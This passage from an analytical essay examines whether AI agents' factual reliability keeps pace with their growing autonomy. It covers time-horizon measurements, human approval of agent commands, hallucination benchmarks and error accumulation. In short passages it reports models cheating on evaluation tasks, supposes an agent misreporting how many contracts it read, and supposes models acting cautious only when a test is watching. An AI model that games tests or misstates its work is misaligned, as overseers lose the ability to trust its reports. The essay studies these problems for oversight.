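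The most recent estimate comes from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which METR published in November 2026 and which uses a suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold a year, compared with sevenfold under the 131-day estimate, so it would be somewhat harder for reliability to keep pace.

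### Why the measure is running out

To place the 50% point accurately, METR needs some tasks that the model usually finishes and some that it usually doesn't. When a model finishes nearly everything, the point lies beyond the longest tasks and the upper end of the interval rises sharply. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that readings above 16 hours are unreliable.

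A second weakness is that the measured horizon can depend heavily on how cheating is scored. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. Its normal rule of scoring runs with cheating as failures gives a horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Discarding them removes all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most, and leaves an interval from 13 hours to more than a year of round-the-clock work. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

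Scoring cheating as failure makes the most sense for anyone deciding what to leave unchecked, because a run that passes the test without doing the work is the kind of result a user would accept by mistake. The same rule may understate a model's capability, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly.

METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models, based partly on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend. In June, it had reasoned similarly about Claude Mythos 5. METR (2026) ran that model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities, and judged the results consistent with progress "roughly on-trend". These are sensible guesses, but because they use the trend to interpret the new models, those models can't also be evidence that the trend has continued.

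Making longer test tasks takes a lot of skilled work. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, more than a year and a half for one full-time specialist. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks in its enlarged suite and used estimates for the rest.

By autumn METR was assessing new models with a handful of hard tasks. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 over ten business days on five tasks chosen to show whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. One was a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR (2026) judged the later Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks that are easy to verify, based mainly on the training contest and information from Anthropic. A handful of tasks can show that one model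 is better than another, but can't support a curve like the one fitted to 228 tasks.

### Criticisms of the task suite

The human times are less certain than the chart suggests. METR's analysis treats each as exactly known, even where few people attempted the task or none succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post by ErnestScribbler (2026), carried that uncertainty through the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more. If the human times were systematically off by as much as people's times usually differ, every horizon would shift up or down by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could really be 5 hours or 28.

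This is reassuring about the growth rate, because an error that affects all tasks equally cancels out when we compare one model with the next. But the error would not be equal if METR had tended to give harder tasks to stronger people. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could be wrong too. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data.

A more basic objection, which METR largely accepts, is that the tasks don't resemble most work. METR describes its tasks as "cleaner" than real jobs, and compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers, who lack an experienced employee's background. It found similar exponential trends in other fields but at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The haulage firm therefore can't infer from a 12-hour horizon in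 software how long a job its agent can do in emissions reporting.

The November suite was partly a response to this criticism. It included open-ended tasks that call for judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two on which models did badly. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The week-long time horizon comes from the same report. Both findings matter for delegation, because a job that takes a person a week usually involves some decisions that no program can score.

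Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the gap between the chart and real work is enormous. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compared METR-style time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of agents. He estimated the horizons from each model's score on ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks. At 80% success, his estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for matching models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models on 1 September, his estimate is 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's internal figure works out at about 12 minutes.

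Some of that last gap comes from the conversion. Three hours in April, doubling every 3.6 months, would have grown to only about seven hours by September, which is still about 35 times as long as 12 minutes.

Naam also lists objections to his own comparison, and the most important seems to be that some real requests are impossible. METR removes broken tasks from its suite, but employees sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, such as finding a bug that doesn't exist. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than a fifth are impossible, no agent can reach 80% at any task length. The internal figures may therefore understate capability considerably. They are still useful for judging delegation, because an agent working alone will also receive impossible requests and should abstain when it does.

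### What people let agents do

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic measured how long Claude Code, its coding agent, worked before stopping. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches, at about the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. At that rate, their length doubles roughly every three and a half months, close to the latest doubling time for METR's time horizon.

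The match is probably a coincidence. Capability jumps when a company releases a new model, but these stretches lengthened smoothly across releases. Anthropic inferred that existing models could already work alone for longer than people let them. According to The Decoder, likely reasons for the rise include experienced users coming to trust the agent and setting it more ambitious tasks, as well as improvements to the product itself. Three months is also a short period from which to project a year.

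Meanwhile, the median stretch stayed at about 45 seconds, so half the time Claude Code stopped within a minute and the user could look at what it had done. Long stretches still matter, because one 45-minute stretch contains as much agent time as 60 median ones. But for most uses, the number of unchecked steps was growing nowhere near sevenfold a year, so the sevenfold requirement fits the heaviest users much better than the average one.

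Anthropic calls the difference between what models could do alone and what people let them do a "deployment overhang". It compared the 45 minutes with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5. But METR's estimate is of how long the work would take a human, and an agent could do several hours of human work in 45 minutes. The estimate is also for tasks that Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing. For an 80% chance, the limit falls to 27 minutes of human work, so some of the overhang may just be reasonable caution.

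OpenAI's figures on its own researchers are more recent. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company reported that it had built an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people still helped with much shorter tasks. Of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The agents' success rate without help on these tasks must therefore have been less than half their overall success rate.

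The same researchers often run several agents at once. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* puts agent use at 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. At that ratio, a researcher who did nothing but watch agents could follow less than a third of their work in real time. Reading a finished result is usually faster than watching an agent produce it, so much of the work could still be reviewed properly, but people have less time to review each hour of agent work as they add agents. Use also varies widely around this average. Fortune (2026) reported that a few people at OpenAI seemed comfortable running many agents, while most used them sparingly.

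The total amount of agent work is also growing. Anthropic found that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, and that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with signs of coding agents more than doubled after late 2025.

### How much approval is worth

Claude Code was built to ask for permission before running a command, which should let a person check every risky step. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off. New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users who have completed about 750 sessions do so in more than 40%.

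A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. So Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one request, partway through, showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% rejected it. About 17% did so when it appeared early in the session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests. The setting was artificial and the testers had nothing of their own at risk, so people protecting their own files might do better. But that doesn't easily explain the decline within a session, since the testers had no more at stake at the beginning than at the end.

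By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. Many factual errors are easier to spot in a plan. If the emissions agent stated in its plan that it would use the calendar year, someone who knew the rules would see the mistake at a glance and prevent 200 steps of work on the wrong period. If the same person approved the agent's commands one by one, they would see requests to open invoices and run sums, none of which would look wrong.

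In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic approval the default for new Claude Code sessions on most paid plans, and in October it announced that most of its other apps would follow. A classifier model now reviews each action and blocks those that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own files. In the tester study, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It missed about an eighth as many as human approval did, so agents could run about eight times as many commands without increasing the number of dangerous ones that get through.

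Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells the agent, and it reports that business customers who use automatic approval produce about 25% more finished code changes. More importantly for factual reliability, the classifier checks for dangerous actions, not false statements. It might stop the haulage firm's agent from uploading the emissions report, because the upload goes outside the firm, but it isn't designed to catch a wrong year in the title. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

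### How trust and review affect each other

People decide how much to check partly from how many mistakes they have seen, and how many they see depends on how much they check. Suppose a share f of the haulage firm's reports contain an error, a clerk reviews a share q of all the reports, and the clerk catches a share d of the flawed ones under review. Then

$$\text{errors the firm sees} = f \times q \times d$$

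Suppose an agent writes 100 reports, 20 of them flawed, and a clerk catches 80% of the flawed reports she reads. If she reads all 100, she finds 16 flawed reports and 4 go out undetected. After a few good months, her manager asks her to read only one in four. She now finds 4, and 16 go out undetected. The agent is as reliable as before, but the manager sees a quarter as many errors and may cut reviews again as a result.

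The tester study suggests that d can fall as well. A clerk who has approved 50 good reports in a row may read the next one less carefully, and so find even fewer errors.

Failures that people notice slow the growth of unsupervised work. A rejected filing or a deleted database makes a firm check more or delegate less, and serious incidents have led companies to restrict their agents. But this depends on the people who delegated the work learning of the errors. If the regulator spots one in ten of the errors the firm misses, the firm would get about two complaints per hundred reports under the lighter review, up from fewer than one under the full review. The manager would still see far fewer errors in total than before, 4 to 6 instead of 16 or 17, and the complaints might arrive a year late. Obvious failures can therefore keep trust roughly in line with reliability, but factual errors that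 are hard to notice mostly don't.

The approval figures don't show that this has happened. Experienced Claude Code users approve more automatically, but they also interrupt the agent more often than beginners do. They may have stopped reading each request so they can watch the whole job, which would be a better use of their attention. People whose early sessions went badly may also have given up long before their 750th, so those who remain could trust the agent more because it works better for them.

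### The data that would settle it

Neither running time nor approval rates reliably indicate how many steps an agent takes unchecked. A 45-minute run might involve ten steps or a thousand, and a person might have read every line or not been watching. Companies that run agents already have the logs to measure this better. They could publish how many steps agents take between one human check and the next, weighting each run by the work it contains so that the thousands of 45-second exchanges don't obscure the long runs. They could also report how often anyone opened a result before it took effect, and what kind of action followed. These figures would need to cover more than programming. Early in 2026, The Decoder summed up Anthropic's findings by saying that agents were thriving in software development and barely existed elsewhere.

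None of that would show how many errors get through. To find out, someone has to check a random sample of unreviewed runs thoroughly. The clerk who reads one report in four already does part of this if she chooses the reports at random. Dividing the 4 errors she finds by the 25 reports she reads gives 16%, the same rate as when she read all 100, so the manager would see that the agent had not improved. A firm that wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its unreviewed runs contain an error would have to check about 300 of them and find no errors, with a reviewer good enough to notice a wrong year.

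## Whether models state fewer falsehoods

The haulage firm can sample its agent's reports to learn how often the agent is wrong on the firm's own work. Most of the evidence on models in general comes from tests with known answers, and the newest results are much better than those from a year ago. Much of the improvement comes from models declining to answer, which helps a person using a chatbot more than it helps a firm that has left an agent to work alone.

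### Three kinds of test

Factuality tests differ mainly in what the model has to work from. In a recall test, it has only what it learned in training, like the haulage firm's agent when it writes the reporting year without looking it up. In a faithfulness test, the model gets a document and must not state anything the document contradicts or fails to support. Miscopying the diesel factor from the regulator's guidance is a faithfulness error. In a search test, the model finds its own sources, so it can also go wrong by choosing a bad page or filling a gap from memory.

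Google's FACTS Leaderboard, published in December 2025, covers all three and adds questions about images. Even the best models got about a third of it wrong, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came first, scored 84% on the search questions, 76% on recall and 69% on faithfulness to a document. The document score is low even though the model has the facts in front of it, because the answers are long and one unsupported claim is enough to fail an answer.

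Newer results cover recall and work with documents. The leading recall test is *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the top score and gives wrong answers to about 5% of the test's very hard questions. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* checks agents' legal work against the case files, and the most careful systems make about three serious errors per hundred tasks.

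Some document tests count other failures along with factual errors. In GDP.pdf, a model answers questions about long professional documents, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met every criterion on only 31% of attempts. An answer can fail by leaving something out, so the 69% failure rate doesn't measure falsehoods alone.

### How to read a hallucination rate

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test, which has 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative publications, aiming for facts that only an expert would know. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in millions of British thermal units per short ton, which is 24.8. A model that answers 25 is partly correct, one that answers 28.0 is incorrect, and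 one that replies that it isn't certain has not attempted the question. The models have no tools and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

Let c, p, i and a be the shares of all questions that a model answers correctly, partly correctly, incorrectly and not at all. Artificial Analysis reports three numbers:

$$\text{accuracy} = c \qquad \text{net score} = 100\,(c - i) \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a} = \frac{i}{1 - c}$$

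The hallucination rate is easy to misread because its denominator leaves out correct answers. A model that gets 99 questions right and one wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%, while a model that gets none right, ten wrong and abstains from 90 has a rate of 10%. The rate measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining when it doesn't give the right answer. Someone relying on the model also needs to know what share of questions it gets right.

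Two of the three numbers are enough to work out wrong answers as a share of all questions. Writing h for the hallucination rate and N for the net score,

$$i = h\,(1 - c) = c - \frac{N}{100}$$

In November 2025, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered 49% of the questions wrongly (0.81 × 0.61). Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it answered 59% of questions correctly and 5% wrongly. It abstained from the remaining 37% or answered them only partly.

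| Model | Results from | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Unanswered or partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Original questions* | | | | | |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Nov 2025 | 36% | 48% | 31% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | Nov 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 54% | 88% | 41% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | spring 2026 | 55% | 49% | 22% | 23% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | 57% | 86% | 37% | 6% |
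| Claude Fable 5 | Aug 2026 | 65% | 63% | 22% | 13% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Sept 2026 | 67% | 73% | 24% | 9% |
| *Questions since October 2026* | | | | | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | autumn 2026 | 68% | 69% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | autumn 2026 | 59% | 11% | 5% | 37% |

The November 2025 figures come from Jackson and colleagues, except those for Gemini 3 Pro, which come from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The later figures come from successive versions of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard and from its replacement. The last two columns and several other entries are calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by a point.

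The trend in these percentages is more informative than their level, which is much higher than the error rate in ordinary use because the test contains only hard questions. An agent adding up diesel invoices, for example, rarely needs to know the heating value of coal coke.

### How much of the fall is knowledge

Under the formula i = h(1 − c), wrong answers fall when a model learns more, which lowers 1 − c, or when it abstains more often instead of guessing, which lowers h. Between GPT-5 and Gemini 4 Carbon, 1 − c fell from 61% to 41%, a factor of 1.5, and h fell from 81% to 11%, a factor of 7.4, so wrong answers fell elevenfold. Gemini 4 Carbon would be wrong on about 7% of questions if it knew as little as GPT-5 but still abstained as readily as it does now, and on about 34% if it kept its knowledge but guessed as readily as GPT-5.

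Starting from GPT-5 makes the improvement look big because that model guessed so much. A fairer comparison uses the model with the best net score at each point in time. When the test came out, that was Claude 4.1 Opus, which was wrong on 31% of questions, about seven times the rate of Gemini 4 Carbon. Later in the month of the test's release, Gemini 3 Pro took the lead despite being wrong on 41%, because it also got many more questions right. The error rate fell ninefold from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Carbon, almost entirely because models declined to answer more often.

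Among the most accurate models, by contrast, wrong answers have roughly halved, mostly because of greater knowledge. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 shared the top accuracy of 39% in the original paper, and were wrong on 49% and 39% of questions respectively. Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model on the current leaderboard, is right on 68% and wrong on 22%. It still answers wrongly on more than two thirds of the questions it doesn't get right, a slightly higher share than Grok 4.

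Anthropic's models improved even less by this measure. From Claude 4.1 Opus to Claude Fable 5.1, accuracy on the original questions rose from 36% to 67%, but wrong answers fell only from 31% to 24%. The hallucination rate rose from 48% to 73%, though perhaps not because the newer model guesses more recklessly. The questions it still misses are presumably harder than the ones it has learned to answer, and may include more on which it has a false belief and so doesn't abstain.

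A model can abstain more without losing much accuracy. Artificial Analysis later put Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy at 56% and that of its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 55%. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that the hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points over the same upgrade. That works out to roughly 17 fewer wrong answers and about one fewer right answer per hundred questions. Most of the guesses that the new model gave up would have been wrong, so it must have had some usable signal of which ones to drop.

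Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, against 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its accuracy was four points higher. If Astra's accuracy was about 60%, as its other scores roughly imply, wrong answers fell from about 40% of questions to 20%. Greater knowledge accounts for two to four points of that drop, depending on whether one counts the change in accuracy or the change in hallucination rate first.

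In October 2026 Artificial Analysis cut its test from 6,000 questions to 3,000, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. For the new version, 1.1, it dropped questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. The company warns that scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable. Most models score lower on the new one, but Claude Fable 5.1's net score rose from 43 to 46 and its wrong answers fell from 24% to 22%. A change of about that size can't explain a fall from 49% to 5%. Since the new questions are harder for most models, the comparison across versions probably understates the improvement, if anything.

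There is also a bias in the other direction. The original authors tested each question on models from many labs to make sure the set was difficult enough. This favours questions that the models of 2025 happened to fail, so a new model with different gaps in its knowledge would do somewhat better even if it knew no more overall.

Time horizons have grown sevenfold a year, while greater knowledge alone has cut wrong answers by a factor of only 1.5 to 2 in about a year. The best models have cut them by a factor of seven to eleven by also declining to answer some questions. Whether factual recall has kept pace with autonomy therefore depends largely on how much is lost when a model abstains.

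### What an abstention costs an agent

Suppose the agent has to answer ten questions from memory for the emissions report, and they are as hard as those in AA-Omniscience. At the rates in the table, an agent running Claude Fable 5.1 would average about two wrong answers and one unanswered question. An agent running Gemini 4 Carbon would average about 0.5 wrong answers and nearly four unanswered questions. If the answers are independent, the chance of answering every question is 35% for the Fable agent and 1% for the Carbon agent. The chance of stating nothing false is 8% for the Fable agent and about 62% for the Carbon agent.

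So the Carbon agent is much safer and much less autonomous. A model that abstained from everything would make no factual errors and finish no work. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would have a net score of zero, which would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the current leaderboard, at 4%. Its net score is at most 46, which implies that it left about half the questions or more unanswered or only partly answered.

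An agent that doesn't know a fact can stop, ask a person, or guess. Often it can also look the fact up, so if it declines to answer from memory, it only has to run a search. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models which know little but abstain readily, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, may be well suited to working this way. Haiku answered only 16% of questions correctly, but it gave wrong answers to 22%, a smaller share than Claude 4.1 Opus.

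A model that can search still needs background knowledge to choose useful search terms. The launch announcement for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a question about MCP, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model without that knowledge might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and get useless results.

Other facts aren't on any website. If the fuel invoices include two lorries that the haulage firm leased to a neighbour in June, only somebody at the firm can say whose emissions they are. An agent that asks at 6 p.m. may sit idle until morning. The sensible policy depends on the cost of waiting, s, and the cost of a mistake, L. An agent whose answer has a probability q of being right should go ahead only if the expected cost of guessing is lower than that of asking:

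$$(1 - q)\,L < s \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > 1 - \frac{s}{L}$$

If an interruption costs the firm £20 and a false filing costs £2,000, the agent should ask unless it is more than 99% sure. If the report is only a draft and a mistake costs £40 to fix, 50% is enough. The same model should therefore abstain much more in the first job than in the second, and a single threshold set in training will be wrong for one of them.

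An agent can also state an assumption and continue. In AA-Briefcase, another Artificial Analysis test, agents carry out office projects of up to 500 steps per task and can't ask questions. Their instructions are to record any assumptions in a closing summary and to abandon a task only if it is impossible. An agent that writes "I took the reporting year to be the calendar year" has signalled its doubt without stopping work, but the note helps only if somebody reads it in time.

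### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, gives the best-known explanation of why models guess when they could abstain. It traces the problem to two stages of training.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Some facts follow a pattern that the model can learn, such as the spelling of a regular plural. Others, such as a stranger's birthday, are arbitrary. A model that could reliably write true statements could also be used to tell true statements from false ones, so writing them is at least as hard as judging them. Judging is very hard when there's no pattern. Kalai and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on the error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model at this stage can be expected to get at least about 20%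 of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to abstain on those birthdays. Kalai and colleagues argue that it mostly doesn't, because developers tune models to do well on benchmarks that give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. Suppose a model has a probability q of guessing correctly, and a wrong answer costs k points:

$$\text{expected score of a guess} = q \times 1 - (1 - q) \times k$$

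An abstention scores zero, so guessing pays whenever

$$q > \frac{k}{1 + k}$$

With no penalty for wrong answers, a model should guess even when it has one chance in 365 of getting a birthday right. With a penalty of one point, as in AA-Omniscience's net score, it should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. A penalty of nine points raises the threshold to 90%. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining.

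OpenAI compared two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. A small version of GPT-5 answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. A ranking by accuracy alone would place o4-mini slightly higher, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

One proposed remedy is to change the mainstream benchmarks and state the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions, which would set how confident a model should be before it answers. This would suit agents, because users could set a high threshold for filings and a low one for drafts. Artificial Analysis has moved some way towards this by basing a third of AA-Omniscience's weight in its general index on the hallucination rate.

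The arithmetic is right, but it leaves much of the variation in hallucination rates unexplained. In November 2025, developers at OpenAI and Anthropic faced the same public benchmarks, yet GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81% and Claude 4.1 Opus had a rate of 48%. Developers evidently have some freedom to resist the incentive. Understanding the problem also did not lead quickly to a fix. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released well after its researchers published the paper, had a rate of 92%. The large falls at Google and OpenAI in 2026 came after a prominent benchmark began to penalise wrong answers, which is consistent with the theory, but better training methods could also have caused them.

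Penalties also can't remove a model's confident errors. If the haulage firm's agent is 97% sure that the regulator uses the calendar year, it will write down the wrong year under any of the scoring rules above. Penalties work only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that when it is 97% sure, it is right about 97% of the time. It is doubtful that agents judge their own success that well.

Commercial pressure may also favor models that guess. People who get "I don't know" from one chatbot can try another that always answers, and might not notice which of them was wrong. Guessing is also useful in some work. Artificial Analysis gives the example of programming, where an attempt that fails its tests does little harm. Removing the reward for guessing in every task would make agents worse at jobs where an easy, reliable check catches bad guesses.

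The most important objection for autonomy is that models may learn to abstain only where a test invites it. Models taking AA-Omniscience are explicitly told that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, while agents are usually told to finish the job. A model could learn to be cautious when given the test's instruction but guess confidently when told to finish a job. Its hallucination rate on short questions would then be weak evidence of what it does at step four of an emissions report.

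### False statements in finished work

Factual errors in agents' work are easiest to picture in research reports. An agent searches the web, reads some pages and writes several thousand words with citations. It may cite a source that doesn't exist, which a quick search will expose. It may also cite a real source that doesn't support the sentence, which is harder to catch because somebody has to open the source and read it.

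*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) had people check answers from four early AI search engines. Citations fully supported only about half of the sentences, and about a quarter of the citations did not support the sentence they were attached to. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025) audited newer systems, including agents that write long research reports. Between 40% and 80% of citations were accurate, depending on the system, so even at the top of that range a report with 50 citations would contain about ten inaccurate ones.

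The two audits used different questions and methods, so they don't establish a trend, and both predate the models of 2026. They also measure whether citations support the sentences they're attached to, and a sentence with a bad citation may still be true. But even a true sentence is a problem if it's unsupported in an unsupervised run, because a later reader would use the citation to check it.

Harvey LAB-AA, a test of AI agents on legal work, gives much more recent evidence. Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, supplied its 120 private tasks, which cover 24 areas of practice. In a similar public task, the agent gets a set of contracts from a company that is up for sale and has to find every clause that a change of ownership would trigger, then write a report for the deal team. Three AI judges mark each piece of work against a list of criteria, and a separate check compares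 it with the source documents. One material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance, reduces the score for the whole task to zero. Artificial Analysis added this rule in version 1.1 because Harvey's studies had found that hallucinations strongly affect which work lawyers prefer.

| Model, at maximum effort | Score | Criteria passed | Material hallucinations per 100 tasks |
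|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (OpenAI) | 20.8% | 94.4% | 3 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 15.0% | 93.8% | 6 |
| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 13.1% | 95.5% | 62 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 8.9% | 96.0% | 168 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 8.6% | 90.6% | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 7.2% | 91.0% | 75 |

The score is the share of tasks on which the work met every criterion and contained no material hallucination, averaged over the judges. A low score can therefore come from missed criteria, hallucinations or both. GPT-6.2 Astra made six material errors per hundred tasks, so at most six tasks in a hundred failed for that reason. It scored 15% mainly because it missed criteria. A model with a 93.8% chance of meeting each of 30 independent criteria would meet all of them about 15% of the time.

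Of the top 15 models, Muse Spark 1.3 passed the most criteria and also had the most material hallucinations. Grading against a list of what a good memo should contain rewards thoroughness but does little to penalise an invented clause. Kalai and colleagues would expect models tuned on such lists to behave this way. If Muse Spark's errors were spread randomly across its work, about 19% of that work would be free of them, compared with 47% for Claude Fable 5.2.

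More computing didn't clearly help. Raising Claude Fable 5.2 from medium to maximum effort increased its cost per task from $9.67 to $39.84 and the share of criteria it passed from 89.3% to 91.0%, but material hallucinations also rose, from 56 to 75 per hundred tasks. Longer work may contain more claims to get wrong.

These results suggest that success on short questions carries over poorly to this type of work. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had nearly equal best net scores on the original AA-Omniscience questions, 44 and 43. On the legal tasks, GPT-6 Astra had 3 material hallucinations per hundred, while Fable 5.2, the successor to Fable 5.1, had 75. The difference between the two sets of results isn't very surprising, because AA-Omniscience tests memory, whereas the legal agents have the facts in their files and need to read them faithfully.

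An agent that has learned to say when it doesn't know a date may still be more willing to write that a contract doesn't give one. OpenAI's models have very few material hallucinations in law, and OpenAI also cut its hallucination rate on short questions nearly in half with GPT-6 Astra. But this evidence comes from one company, and GPT-5.6 Sol isn't among the leading results on the new legal test. Scores from the test's earlier version aren't comparable, so there is no record of whether legal hallucinations have been falling. Running GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus through the current version would be a fairly inexpensive way to measure a year's change.

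The check compares the finished document with the case files, so it would probably miss a covering message in which the agent said it had read all 19 contracts after opening only 15. Recall tests and search tests don't cover this type of error either.

For a firm choosing an agent, the difference between models currently matters more than a year of average progress. Suppose legal jobs become seven times as long and the rate of material errors per unit of work stays the same. An agent like GPT-6 Astra would make about one material error every five jobs, while an agent like Claude Fable 5.2 would make about five per job. Both figures assume that early errors don't cause later ones and that the agent never corrects its errors.

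## Whether errors accumulate or are corrected during a long task

When a task is seven times as long, an agent may make more or less than seven times as many errors, depending largely on whether it repairs its mistakes, builds on them, or becomes more likely to make others. Researchers have studied this in two ways, with results that seem to conflict. Some have measured how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and in their results agents look less likely to fail the further they get into a task. Others have gone through runs step by step and found that one wrong step makes the next far more likely to be wrong.

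### A constant chance of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, supposed that an agent's hazard rate is the same in every minute of a task, counting minutes by the time a person would need. The chance of getting through a task of length t is then

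$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

where λ is the hazard rate. This is $p^n$ with minutes in place of steps. Radioactive atoms decay by the same rule, so an agent's 50% horizon is its half-life. It also explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do two. If it has an even chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Ord judged that the model fitted METR's results about as well as METR's logistic curve, although the model has one adjustable number and the curve has two. The model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent at the time, METR's figures were 15 minutes and 59 minutes. That ratio is 0.25, and its difference from the prediction is within the margin of error. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of parts in which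 failing any part means failing the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

People didn't fit the constant hazard rate model. They succeeded on about half of tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant hazard rate would give them a 0.4% chance on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing failed parts of a task. He also pointed out that METR had pooled people of different ability, which can produce a curve of this shape on its own.

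### A chance of failure that falls

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rate change over the course of a task:

$$S(t) = e^{-(\lambda t)^k} \qquad \text{hazard rate} = k\lambda^k t^{\,k-1}$$

If k is 1, this is Ord's model. The hazard rate rises with length if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. At k = 0.6, it drops by 24% each time the length doubles.

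Hamilton found that k was significantly below 1 for every model, which means the hazard rate falls as a task goes on. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. This result persuaded Ord to give up the constant hazard rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A better fit alone would not have been strong evidence, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. Ord estimated k at about 0.6 for most agents. Newer models have a much lower λ, so they fail less often at every task length, but their k has barely changed.

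The value of k makes a large difference to anyone who needs high reliability. Take an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours:

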